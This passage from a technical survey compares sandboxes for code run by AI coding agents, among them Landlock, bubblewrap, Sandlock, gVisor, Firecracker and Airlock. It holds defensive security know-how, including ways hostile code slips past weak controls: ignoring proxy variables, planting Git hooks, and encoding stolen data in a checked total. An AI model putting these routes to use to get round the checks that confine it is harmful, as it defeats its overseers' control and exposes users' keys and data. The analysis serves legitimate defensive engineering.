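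An agent application could instead inspect each command before running it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls such checks insufficient, because the application cannot see what happens after a command starts another program. The kernel's restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

### Namespaces, capabilities and cgroups

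A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. In a mount namespace, a launcher can leave out the home directory, so the snippet has no path to the SSH key. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until somebody adds one. In a process ID namespace, the snippet has no process IDs for the developer's other programs, so it cannot stop them or read their memory. The other types separate user and group IDs, message queues, host names, clocks and the directory of control groups.

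Namespaces do not limit what a process does with the resources it can see. If the project folder is visible and writable, the snippet can delete everything in it.

Creating most kinds of namespace requires administrative power. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into units called capabilities. Kerrisk (2018) explains in *Understanding user namespaces* that a process can hold some capabilities without the rest. For example, one covers changing the system clock, and a much broader one covers mounting file systems and creating namespaces. Removing capabilities restricts a process that started with them, but it does not restrict the snippet, which runs as an ordinary user and needs no capability to read the developer's files.

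Since Linux 3.8, any process can create a user namespace. The process then holds every capability inside the new namespace and none outside it, so it can build the other namespaces it needs. This lets a developer start a sandbox without an administrator's password, but it also lets ordinary programs reach kernel code that only administrators could reach before. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes this as widening the kernel's attack surface.

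Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces by default since version 24.04, so sandboxes that need them require an exception. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to grant the exception only to the program that builds the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to its coding agent, Codex, gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Either change lets the sandbox start, but OpenAI's also exposes more of the kernel to programs outside the sandbox.

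Control groups (cgroups) limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes can use. The kernel enforces these limits as it allocates each resource, which makes them hard to evade. Cgroups don't restrict access to files or servers.

### Landlock

Landlock lets a Linux process restrict itself and its future children without any special privilege. The process lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files or connecting to a TCP port. It then adds rules that allow those actions for particular folders or ports. Once the process applies this ruleset, the kernel refuses every listed action that no rule allows. The process can add more rulesets later, but they can only narrow its access, and it cannot remove any.

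To confine the snippet, a launcher could list all file actions and allow reading only in the system folders and the records folder. The snippet could then run Python and read the records, but the kernel would refuse to open the SSH key.

Landlock's network rules specify ports but not hosts, so a rule that allows port 443 allows encrypted connections to any web server. The available restrictions depend on the kernel version. Rules for TCP ports arrived in version 4 of Landlock's interface, limits on signals to other processes in version 6, rules for UDP ports in version 10, and rules for capabilities and namespaces in version 12. On an older kernel, a program has to drop the missing restrictions or refuse to start. Salaün recommends dropping them, since some protection is better than none. This is good advice for a program that uses Landlock to limit the damage from its own bugs, but it is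 riskier for a sandbox that holds hostile code, because the operator may rely on a restriction that is not in force.

Within one ruleset, access granted to a folder applies to everything below it, and a narrower rule cannot take that access away. The launcher therefore can't allow writes to the whole project and then forbid them in its `.git` folder. Git runs scripts from that folder, so a hostile package could leave a script there that runs at the developer's next commit, outside the sandbox and with access to the SSH key. The launcher can prevent this by using a mount namespace to mount `.git` read-only on top of the writable project.

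### Seatbelt and the Windows equivalents

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which applies a written profile to a process and its children. A profile can restrict files, network connections and communication with other programs. Claude Code's profile blocks every network connection except the one to a filtering proxy. It also blocks Apple Events, the messages that one Mac application uses to control another. Anthropic warns that allowing these messages removes the isolation of code execution, because a sandboxed command can then launch applications outside the sandbox, which is the kind of indirect route Garfinkel warns about.

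Windows has several isolation features, but InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports that none of them fully met OpenAI's requirements. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes three that the company considered:

- AppContainer provides strong isolation for applications that know in advance what they need. A coding agent may run any compiler, shell or package manager.
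- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It is separate from the developer's own files and tools, and Home editions of Windows do not include it.
- Integrity levels stop a less trusted process from writing to more trusted files. If Codex lowered the level of the project folder, every other low-trust process on the machine could write there too.

OpenAI instead built a sandbox from Windows permissions. The sandbox creates an identity that belongs to no real user and gives it write access to the project folder. Codex then starts each command with a restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice, once against the user's permissions and once against those of the sandbox's identity. Both checks must pass, so a command can write to the project but not to the rest of the user's files.

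The first prototype tried to block network access by setting environment variables that sent common tools' traffic to a dead address. A program could ignore these variables and open a connection directly, so Wiesen calls the block "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from that account. Setting this up requires administrator rights. OpenAI had tried to avoid this but found no other way to apply a firewall rule only to sandboxed commands.

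### How coding agents combine the mechanisms

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that creates namespaces and then starts a command inside them. Nsjail does the same and adds a syscall filter. Both apply rules that the operator fixes in advance. Wang and Zheng note that nsjail has no network rules for particular hosts and doesn't let the agent application change the policy during a run.

Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. It mounts the disk as read-only and the project folder as writable, then makes sensitive subfolders such as `.git` read-only again. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex can fall back on Landlock where bubblewrap does not work, but it refuses policies that the fallback cannot enforce. Landlock handles policies that protect a subfolder inside a writable folder poorly.

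Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux. Each command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and a relay carries its traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts. Tools find the proxy through environment variables, as in OpenAI's Windows prototype, but here a program that ignores them cannot connect to any outside host. The proxy does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

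OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, puts the whole agent in the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes the start-up sequence, which in outline is as follows:

1. A privileged supervisor prepares a network namespace whose only exit leads to a proxy.
2. The supervisor blocks dangerous system calls for itself, including those that mount file systems.
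3. The new process enters the network namespace and switches to an unprivileged user.
4. The process applies its Landlock rules.
5. The process installs the final syscall filter, which also stops it from creating user namespaces.

The order matters because entering the namespace requires privileges that the process then gives up, and changing users requires system files that Landlock may later block. OpenShell's proxy also checks which program is making a connection, so an operator can, for example, let the package installer contact the registry but refuse the same connection to other programs.

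| | Codex on Linux | Claude Code on Linux | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| File restrictions | Bubblewrap, or Landlock as a fallback | Bubblewrap | Landlock |
| Syscall filter | Yes | Optional, to block local sockets | Yes |
| Files a command can read by default | Almost all | Almost all | Listed folders only |
| Network by default | Off | No hosts allowed without approval | No hosts allowed without approval |
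| If the kernel cannot enforce the file policy | Refuses the policy | Runs commands without a sandbox | Runs without the missing file restrictions |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the table describes it when enabled. Users can configure both Claude Code and OpenShell not to start when the protection is unavailable.

By default, Codex and Claude Code normally allow the snippet to read the SSH key. The network restrictions stop it from sending the key directly to an attacker, but it can still print the key, which puts it in the model's context. To prevent the snippet from reading the key at all, a developer has to restrict reading as well. OpenAI publishes a sample policy that denies access to the whole disk and then allows access to the project and a minimal set of system folders.

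Even a strict policy may not cover the whole agent. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but its tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules. So a sandbox rule that hides the SSH key from shell commands does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in the company's separate sandbox program to put everything behind one boundary.

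NVIDIA describes OpenShell as providing "kernel-level isolation". Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp are kernel-level in that the kernel enforces them, but they do not isolate the code from the kernel itself.

### Sandlock's division of labour

Sandlock is designed for an agent that runs many short commands on a developer's Linux machine. Wang and Zheng assign each decision to the earliest mechanism that can make it reliably. They compile decisions known before the program starts into Landlock or seccomp rules. These rules cover readable and writable folders, TCP ports, signals to other processes, and system calls that the program should never make.

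Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as the address it tries to contact. Sandlock sends the system calls that need these decisions to a supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox under the developer's own account. If neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can enforce a policy without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

Sandlock sets up its restrictions before any untrusted code runs. It creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and then the syscall filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready to receive notifications, then starts the requested program. Sandlock requires version 6 of Landlock's interface, which came with Linux 6.12, and will not run with a weaker policy on an older kernel.

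Sandlock looks up each allowed host name once, at the start, and keeps the resulting address, so an attacker cannot redirect an approved name to another machine during the run. Sandlock can also use a local proxy to restrict web requests by method and path, for example to permit downloads from a registry but not uploads. For encrypted traffic, the sandboxed program has to trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt it. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the destination.

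The agent application can supply a function that tightens the policy in response to events. For instance, the function could detect that the test runner is about to start and withdraw the network access that the installer needed. The function needs the new program's command-line arguments, which are in memory that another thread could change. Sandlock therefore first freezes every thread and process that might share that memory. If it cannot freeze them, it does not start the program.

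Wang and Zheng do not treat the arguments as a security boundary. A rule that blocks the download tool `curl` by name fails if hostile code renames the tool or writes its own, whereas removing network access works whatever the program is called.

### Reversible writes and separate stages

Sandlock can also capture file changes. When a program writes to a file, the supervisor redirects the write to a separate directory and leaves the original untouched. If the program reads the file again, it gets the changed version. At the end, the developer can inspect the changes and commit or discard them. If the snippet deletes all the old reports by mistake, discarding the changes restores them. Sandlock cannot reverse network effects, such as a message the program has already sent to another machine.

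Sandlock connects the separately confined stages of a task in a pipeline. In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage reads a file in a private folder and passes the text to a second stage, which converts it to capital letters. The second stage has no access to the folder, so hostile code that takes over that stage can use the text it receives but cannot open anything in the folder.

Even with the stages separated, a compromised stage can send misleading or malicious text through the pipe to the next one. Sandlock also cannot check whether the developer has divided the task sensibly. It enforces the policy as written, even if that policy gives one stage both the records and an open network connection.

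### What Sandlock's tests measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Running `/bin/echo`, a program that only prints text, took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 of which Sandlock added. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. If an agent ran thirty commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each one would add nearly eight seconds of waiting per minute, while Sandlock would add 0.15 seconds. The agent can avoid much of Docker's delay by keeping one container open, but its commands then share a sandbox.

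The database server Redis ran at the same speed under Sandlock as without it, within the variation between runs. It handled about 75,200 write requests a second with Sandlock and 75,500 without. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed. The test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the kernel handled most operations without the supervisor.

Rules for particular hosts slow communication because the supervisor handles each message. In a test that sent 256 bytes back and forth between two sandboxed programs, these rules raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 in Docker. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a call to a language model that takes seconds, but they could slow a program that exchanges many small messages. The evaluation does not include timings for captured file writes, which also go through the supervisor by default.

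Sandlock passed all ten of the checks that Wang and Zheng ran on its restrictions. It allowed the reads, writes and connections that the policy permitted and refused the others. Only pipeline stages with access to a private folder could read it. Sandlock also enforced its limits on memory and the number of processes. These fixed checks show that it applied the policy correctly in ordinary cases. They do not test its resistance to attack, since none of them includes an attempt to win a race, crash the supervisor or exploit the kernel.

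### The monthly report in five stages

The developer could use Sandlock to divide the example task into the following stages, with the customer records in their own folder. Every stage can also read the system folders it needs to run.

| Stage | Can also read | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the package | List of required packages | Package folder | Registry only |
| Run the tests | Project and packages | Temporary folder | None |
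| Total the records | Records and packages | Nothing | None |
| Check the total | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Write the report | Checked total | Reports folder, with changes captured | None |

During installation, a hostile package can run its own script and contact the registry, but it cannot read the records, the project's source code or the SSH key. Its code stays in the package folder and may run again in the next two stages. In the test stage it can read the source code, but it has no network access and cannot rewrite the tests.

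Only the third stage can read the customer records. It has no network access and cannot write files, so apart from covert channels, it can pass data on only through the pipe to the next stage. The next stage is meant to stop a hostile package from printing the records instead of the total.

The checking program accepts only a number of up to twelve digits. This greatly reduces the possible leak, but the package can still report a false total that encodes other data. Twelve digits allow 10^12 values, or about 40 bits. That is enough to leak one ten-digit telephone number per run, so the developer should also limit how often the stage can run. The checking program must not load the installed package, because the package could then tamper with the check.

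In the final stage, code with a wrong path cannot delete the home directory, because the kernel blocks changes outside the reports folder. The developer can review changes inside that folder before committing them.

No stage can read the SSH key as long as the agent runtime starts each stage with the right policy and both Sandlock and the host kernel enforce it.

### A small tool with a large base

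Sandlock adds only about 7,000 lines to a trusted computing base that already includes the entire host kernel. A flaw in the kernel code that opens files could defeat the policy even if Sandlock itself had no bugs.

Sandlock also leaves much of the kernel reachable. Its syscall filter is a denylist, mainly of calls that Landlock does not cover, so most other calls, including any added in new versions of Linux, go straight to the kernel.

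Sandboxed code can also reach the supervisor, which has the developer's permissions, so a serious flaw in the supervisor could expose the SSH key even without a kernel flaw. Rules for web requests and captured writes give the developer more control, but they also add code that an attacker can try to exploit.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a deliberately small code base may make an agent easier to audit but does not guarantee strong isolation.

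Seatbelt, AppContainer, bubblewrap and ordinary containers also share the host kernel. NVIDIA recommends virtualization to keep hostile code away from that kernel, and argues that the overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Prasakis (2026), who presents a microVM sandbox for macOS in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than microVMs. Prasakis finds Seatbelt harder to compare with microVMs because it also enforces a detailed policy, and argues that which is stronger depends on the threat model.

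For a developer worried about wrong paths and packages that search for keys, Sandlock's detailed rules may be more useful than a separate kernel with the whole home directory shared into it. The rules offer much less protection against code that attacks the kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude such attacks from their threat model and recommend a microVM for machines where mutually hostile customers run code.

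## User-space kernels, microVMs and separate supervisor machines

Some sandboxes protect the host kernel by placing a second kernel between it and the untrusted code. The second kernel can be an ordinary process, as in gVisor, or the guest kernel of a microVM, as in Firecracker. Airlock, a research design from 2026, also moves the supervisor into its own virtual machine.

Suppose the Python snippet opens the file of customer records and reads the first 4 kilobytes. In a container, the host kernel looks up the path, checks the permissions and fetches the data. With a user-space kernel or a microVM, a second kernel does much of this work.

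### A file read in gVisor

Google released gVisor as open source in 2018, and Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents, according to the gVisor blog. gVisor's main component, the Sentry, is a user-space kernel written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The Sentry implements files, memory, processes and networking itself and never passes a program's system calls through to the host. If the snippet requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own table.

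A file read does need the host, because the data are on the host's disk. A helper process called the Gofer controls which files the Sentry can reach. With the default settings, the read works roughly like this:

1. Before the snippet starts, the Gofer builds a view of the file system that contains only the container's files. It gives the Sentry an open descriptor for each mounted folder.
2. The snippet asks to open the records file. A seccomp filter returns the "trap" verdict, so the host kernel skips the call and the Sentry takes over.
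3. The Sentry looks up the path with its own file-system code. It then opens the file relative to the Gofer's descriptor, using a host system call of its own.
4. The Sentry reads the data, places them in the snippet's memory and lets the snippet continue.

The Sentry itself runs in a process sandbox with few privileges, and a syscall filter normally stops it from starting other programs or opening network connections on the host. The gVisor project's introduction for security researchers concludes that an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* therefore does not count a flaw in the Sentry alone as an escape. It also does not count access to a folder that the operator has mounted, so if a developer mounts the home directory, the snippet can read the SSH key without escaping the sandbox.

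The barrier around the Sentry used to be stricter. Until 2023, the Gofer opened every file by default, and the filter could forbid the Sentry from opening any. gVisor (2023) changed the default because the round trips to the Gofer were slow. Looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast, and the project's real-world benchmarks ran in 12% less time. But the filter now has to let the Sentry open files, and the Sentry needs the Gofer's power to override file permissions. If hostile code takes over the Sentry, keeping that code inside the mounted folders and away from the SSH key depends more on Linux's file-system isolation. Operators can restore the older arrangement, which gVisor's *Filesystem* describes as more secure but slower.

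Some attacks bypass the Sentry because the snippet's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, and the host kernel handles the traps and interrupts they cause. gVisor's *Security Model* mentions a past flaw in this area that required no particular system call and also affected Xen, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines).

### The same read in Firecracker

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, a program that creates a virtual machine and imitates its devices. Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote it for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on shared machines. The paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how the monitor works with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that controls the processor's virtualization features.

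The snippet now runs in a microVM with its own Linux kernel and a virtual disk, which can be a single large file on the host. The read proceeds as follows:

1. The snippet makes its system call to the guest kernel.
2. The guest kernel looks up the path and works out which blocks of the virtual disk hold the data. If it already has those blocks in memory, it returns them without involving the host.
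3. Otherwise, the guest kernel puts a request for the blocks in a queue and notifies the virtual disk. The notification interrupts the guest and returns control to KVM, which alerts Firecracker.
4. Firecracker reads the blocks from the disk file with an ordinary host system call and copies them into the guest's memory.
5. KVM signals to the guest that the data are ready.

Agache and colleagues chose a virtual disk over shared folders for Firecracker for security reasons. File systems are large and complex, and a guest that can only request blocks cannot reach most of the host's file-system code. The virtual disk takes about 1,400 lines of code. Firecracker receives block numbers, not paths, so a program in the guest cannot use a symbolic link to redirect it to another host file. This is less convenient for the developer, who has to copy the project into the disk file and copy the report out.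 The host also cannot easily enforce rules for individual files, because it has no record of which blocks belong to which file.

In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, while QEMU, the general-purpose monitor that AWS chose not to use, had more than 1.4 million lines of code. QEMU can emulate over 40 devices, while Firecracker emulates little more than a disk, a network card and a serial port.

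A wrapper called the jailer puts the Firecracker process in a sandbox before the guest starts. Its filter allows 24 system calls, compared with roughly 300 in Docker's default profile. An attacker who controls the guest kernel and exploits the virtual disk would take over a process that can reach little beyond the microVM's own files. To read the SSH key, the attacker would still need a flaw in the host kernel that is reachable through one of those 24 calls. A flaw in KVM would be more serious because KVM runs inside the host kernel, so an attacker who exploited it from the guest would bypass both Firecracker and the jailer.

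### Why the guest kernel leaves the base and KVM stays

Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as untrusted. In the worst case, an attacker replaces it entirely. The replacement can read all of the microVM's memory and send any request to the virtual devices, but it cannot read the host's memory, because the processor translates every guest address through a second set of tables that the guest cannot change. The snippet therefore cannot read an SSH key on the host, whatever the guest kernel does, so the guest kernel is outside the trusted computing base for that claim.

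KVM maintains those tables, and it runs with the host kernel's full privileges. A single wrong entry could expose the host's memory, so KVM belongs to the trusted computing base. So does the rest of the host kernel, as with a container, and Firecracker relies on Linux to schedule its work and reach the disk and network. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that Firecracker thereby "inherits a larger trusted compute base". KVM alone had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, more than twice as many as Firecracker.

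By line count, neither gVisor nor Firecracker has a smaller trusted computing base for the SSH-key claim than a container does. Both still rely on the whole host kernel, and both add software of their own. But they reduce how much kernel code a guest can reach. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, and say that a virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code. The second point comes from AWS's experience, not a measurement, but it is a reason to expect fewer flaws in the code a guest can reach.

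The guest kernel is part of the trusted computing base again when the claim concerns something inside the microVM. If the developer ran all five stages of the monthly report in one microVM, the guest kernel would have to stop the hostile package from reading the customer records during installation. A package that exploited the guest kernel could read the records without leaving the microVM. Running each stage in a separate microVM would remove the guest kernel from the base for this claim too.

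### Leaks through a shared processor

AWS also wanted Firecracker to protect customers from leaks through shared hardware. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an Intel server and found that Firecracker added almost no protection of its own. With the kernel's defences off, one attack leaked data between microVMs but not between ordinary processes. Other attacks worked even with the defences AWS recommended. The researchers used an older version of the processor's microcode because an update would have made some of the tests impossible.

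AWS replied that additional measures kept its own services safe, but agreed that Firecracker protects against such leaks only when combined with processor updates and secure host and guest kernels. The guest kernel is therefore again part of the trusted computing base for any claim that a microVM's data cannot leak to its neighbour. gVisor also relies on the host kernel and the hardware to defend against these attacks.

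*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandboxes for agents, excludes leaks between customers because it assumes a single operator. That assumption is reasonable for a company that runs only its own agents on a server. On a developer's laptop, however, an attacker could still steal the SSH key that programs on the host use, so Weissman and colleagues include attacks on the host in their threat model.

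### What a second kernel costs

In 2020, Firecracker could start a microVM and reach application code in under 125 milliseconds with a stripped-down guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel added another 900 milliseconds. With the stripped-down kernel, starting five microVMs, one for each stage of the monthly report, would add about 0.6 seconds, not counting the time to move files between them. That delay hardly matters for a monthly report, but it would slow down an agent that starts a new sandbox for every command. Sandlock can start one in a few milliseconds.

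AWS keeps some microVMs running in reserve because Lambda customers may be waiting for a reply. *Aquifer* (2026), which describes a system for serving microVM snapshots, explains that the startup delay is hard to avoid because each new microVM needs its own virtual processors, devices and KVM data structures. The main remedy is to restore a saved copy of a machine that has already started. gVisor can do the same with its sandboxes. In November 2026, the gVisor project reported restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory in 939 milliseconds from disk, or in 71 milliseconds if the host already had the copy in memory.

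Firecracker itself used about 3 MB of memory per microVM, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. The guest's own memory use can be much larger. An agent's microVM is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then needs a lot of memory when a tool runs. When the tool exits, the guest kernel marks its memory as free, but the host often keeps that memory assigned to the microVM. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) modified Firecracker and the guest kernel so that the guest notifies the host when a tool has finished or a wait has begun. On six recorded tasks, this reduced the memory the host had to supply by 34% to 45%, depending on the agent program, and increased running time by 1% to 5%. The guest can report only on its own memory, so a false report should harm only the guest, but the new channel adds code that a hostile guest can reach.

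The Sentry uses the host's memory as an ordinary process does, so it can take and release memory as needed, but it slows down system calls and input and output. A gVisor post about its use at the company Ant (gVisor, 2021) put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. gVisor has since changed its default interception method, so the current figure may differ. gVisor's *Production guide* says that databases and other programs with heavy disk or network use slow down, while programs that mostly compute run at nearly full speed. The snippet that totals the records would probably lose little speed, but a package installation that writes thousands of small files could take noticeably longer.

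In 2020, Firecracker's virtual disk handled about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because it processed them one at a time. It also did not force written data to the physical disk, so a power failure could have lost data that a program treated as saved. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second, a third of the host's speed. Agache and colleagues found this adequate for Lambda and expected to improve it.

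Firecracker runs an ordinary Linux kernel, and the only software AWS found that didn't work on it needed particular hardware. gVisor's Sentry supports only the features its developers have reimplemented. A missing feature can break a task, but it also leaves less code for an attacker to reach. Tencent compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times and found compatibility problems in about 1.7% of its test cases, which its engineers then fixed. In September 2026, gVisor announced support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

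The choice may also depend on the machine. Firecracker needs KVM, which many cloud virtual machines do not offer or offer only at reduced speed, while gVisor's default method works without KVM. gVisor can also use KVM to separate programs' memory, and its *Platform Guide* recommends this on physical machines for speed. *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a sandbox more secure by itself, because the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call.

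### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

gVisor and Firecracker both fail if hostile code takes over the host kernel. The attacker can then change the policy, steal the credentials and rewrite the logs. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, try to keep all of these safe even then. They put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another.

The host kernel can read all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware block that access, but the host still decides when the machine runs and how much memory it gets. Airlock uses Arm's version, in which a small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls the tables that separate the machines' memory, as KVM does on an ordinary host.

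The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. Its only links to the outside are a shared file system and a socket connection, both of which the supervisor's machine provides. When the snippet reads the customer records, the following happens:

1. The kernel in the agent's machine turns the read into a file request and places it in memory that only the two machines share.
2. It asks the firmware to signal the supervisor's machine. The host does not handle the signal.
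3. A file server in the supervisor's machine asks a policy engine whether to allow the request. If so, it reads the file from its own disk and places the data in the shared memory.
4. The supervisor's machine logs the access and signals that the data are ready.

Network requests follow a similar route. Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock on OpenShell and run its supervisor in the second machine, where it opens all approved connections. The agent has only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests.

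| | gVisor | Firecracker | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the snippet's system call | Sentry | Guest kernel | Kernel in the agent's machine |
| Requests that leave the sandbox | A limited set of host system calls | Disk blocks and network packets | File requests and socket data |
| Enforces the outer boundary | Host kernel | KVM and the processor | Firmware and the processor |
| Policy survives a compromised inner kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exception for file rules |
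| Policy survives a compromised host kernel | No | No | Yes |

The exception is file rules that differ between users. The policy engine has separate rules for the agent's user and for root, but it relies on the kernel in the agent's machine to identify which user sent a request. An attacker who controls that kernel can label any request as root's, so that only the broader limits Airlock sets for root apply. To reliably keep a file from the agent, the developer has to leave it out of the shared file system or forbid every user from accessing it.

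Airlock protects what is in the supervisor's machine, but a compromised host can read the laptop's ordinary disk. If the SSH key stays in the developer's home directory, its safety still depends on the host kernel. The developer would have to move the key into the supervisor's machine to gain the extra protection.

Airlock does not fully solve Lampson's confinement problem either. The agent's machine sometimes needs the host to handle accesses to device settings, so if the host were also hostile, the agent could encode customer records in the values or timing of those accesses. Airlock reduces the opportunities for this, but Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim that it removes them.

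### Logs that outlast the supervisor

The supervisor's machine regularly sends its log to an outside service that can add entries but cannot change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the supervisor's machine therefore cannot rewrite entries the service has already stored. By default, the machine sends file records every two seconds, so the attacker could erase any not yet sent. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the service has stored the record of it.

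The log would record that the snippet opened the customer records and which servers the agent contacted, but not what the snippet computed or why the agent made a connection. If the policy allowed a server that an attacker also used, the log would list a connection to it as approved.

### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock. Airlock raised the mean time per task by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the model, which Airlock does not slow down. Local system time, which covers shell commands, file access and the agent program's own work, rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. These figures exclude the outside log, which raised the mean time per task to 95.0 seconds, about 11% more than without Airlock.

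The agent's steps varied between runs, so small differences are unreliable. Disk-heavy tasks, for instance, finished 4% faster with Airlock, but the agent also took fewer steps in those runs. Local system time per step rose by 28%, which is probably a better measure of the overhead.

Socket throughput fell by 51% to 70% but was still at least 4.1 gigabits a second, more than the 2.5 gigabits a second the test board's network card could carry. Short messages were slightly faster than before. Small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long, which could slow a database.

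The baseline already ran OpenShell and the agent inside one confidential virtual machine, so the 7% is the overhead of adding the second machine. Moving from a container or an ordinary microVM might add more. No commercial processor with Arm's technology was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a board that imitates it in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. The security guarantees also depend on the real hardware and its firmware working as Arm specifies, which tests on the board cannot establish.

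### Fewer lines or a narrower interface?

Abdollahi and colleagues set out to preserve policies and logs with "a small trusted computing base". The components they trust include the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine: a kernel, the OpenShell supervisor, the policy engines, the file and socket servers and the logging service. The supervisor's machine and the agent's machine both run Linux 6.12. Not counting Linux, Airlock adds or changes about 12,600 lines of code, of which about 9,500 are in the firmware or the supervisor machine's own programs.

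For claims about policies and logs, Airlock removes the host kernel and the virtual machine monitor from the trusted computing base but adds another Linux kernel. That kernel can omit many drivers and services that a laptop needs, so the total amount of trusted code may be smaller. It is still far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyze completely.

The stronger argument for Airlock is its narrow interface. In an ordinary process sandbox, hostile code can make hundreds of different system calls to the kernel that protects the supervisor. In Airlock, it can send file requests and socket data to the supervisor's machine and make a limited set of calls to the firmware. Many attacks on Linux begin with an unusual system call, and hostile code in Airlock cannot make one to the trusted kernel. Ghosn and Kogias, who argued that the width of an interface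 matters more than the amount of trusted code, are among Airlock's designers.

Even so, the file server translates the agent's requests into system calls on the trusted kernel, so hostile input can influence that kernel's file-system code. Agache and colleagues avoided such sharing in Firecracker for this reason. Airlock shares files despite the risk because its policy must distinguish one file from another, which a virtual disk would not allow. The supervisor must also interpret the agent's web requests and handle replies from outside servers, and an attacker may have written either.

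Since both machines run the same version of Linux, they may also share flaws. Both contain the Linux code for the socket connection, for example, and an attacker can study that code at leisure in the agent's machine before attacking the supervisor's. gVisor avoids this overlap because the Sentry and the host kernel have no code in common.

Airlock could reduce the exposure without replacing Linux. By default, the trusted kernel processes the agent's socket data, because this was faster on the test board. A flaw in the kernel code that does this could give an attacker the whole trusted machine, including the policies and credentials. Airlock can instead process the data in an ordinary program, which the developer could confine with a syscall filter. The trusted computing base would have about as many lines of code as before, but an attacker would need a second flaw to get from that program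 to the kernel.

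## WebAssembly: confinement by compilation

Sandlock, gVisor and Firecracker let untrusted code run ordinary machine instructions and rely on a kernel or the processor to limit the effects. WebAssembly, a portable code format that every major browser can run, limits which instructions a program can contain. It has no instruction for a system call and none that can address memory outside the program's region. A program called the runtime checks the code, translates it into machine code that keeps to these limits, and runs the result inside its own process.

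### Masking addresses

WebAssembly grew out of software fault isolation, which restricts the instructions in machine code so that it cannot reach memory outside its region. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) presented the technique for programs that load extensions from other developers. The database POSTGRES, for example, let users add functions written in C, and a bug in one could corrupt the database. Running each extension in a separate process would have prevented this, but a round trip between two processes took about 205 microseconds on one test machine, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary function call.

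Wahbe and colleagues instead gave each extension its own segments within the host program's memory, one for code and one for data. All addresses in a segment start with the same bits. Suppose the data segment's addresses run from 20000000 to 20FFFFFF in hexadecimal, and the extension tries to write to 35001234, which belongs to the database. Two extra instructions run before the write:

1. The first clears the leading digits, which leaves 00001234.
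2. The second sets them to the segment's own, which gives 20001234.

The write may ruin the extension's own data, but it cannot touch the database. Jumps get the same treatment with the code segment's digits.

Hostile code might jump directly to the write and skip the extra instructions. The write therefore takes its address from a register that only the extra instructions may change, so the register always holds an address in the right segment. When the host program loads an extension, a verifier rejects any code that breaks this rule. This keeps the compiler that inserted the instructions out of the trusted computing base, because the verifier would catch its mistakes. An extension that needs a system call has to go through trusted code in another segment.

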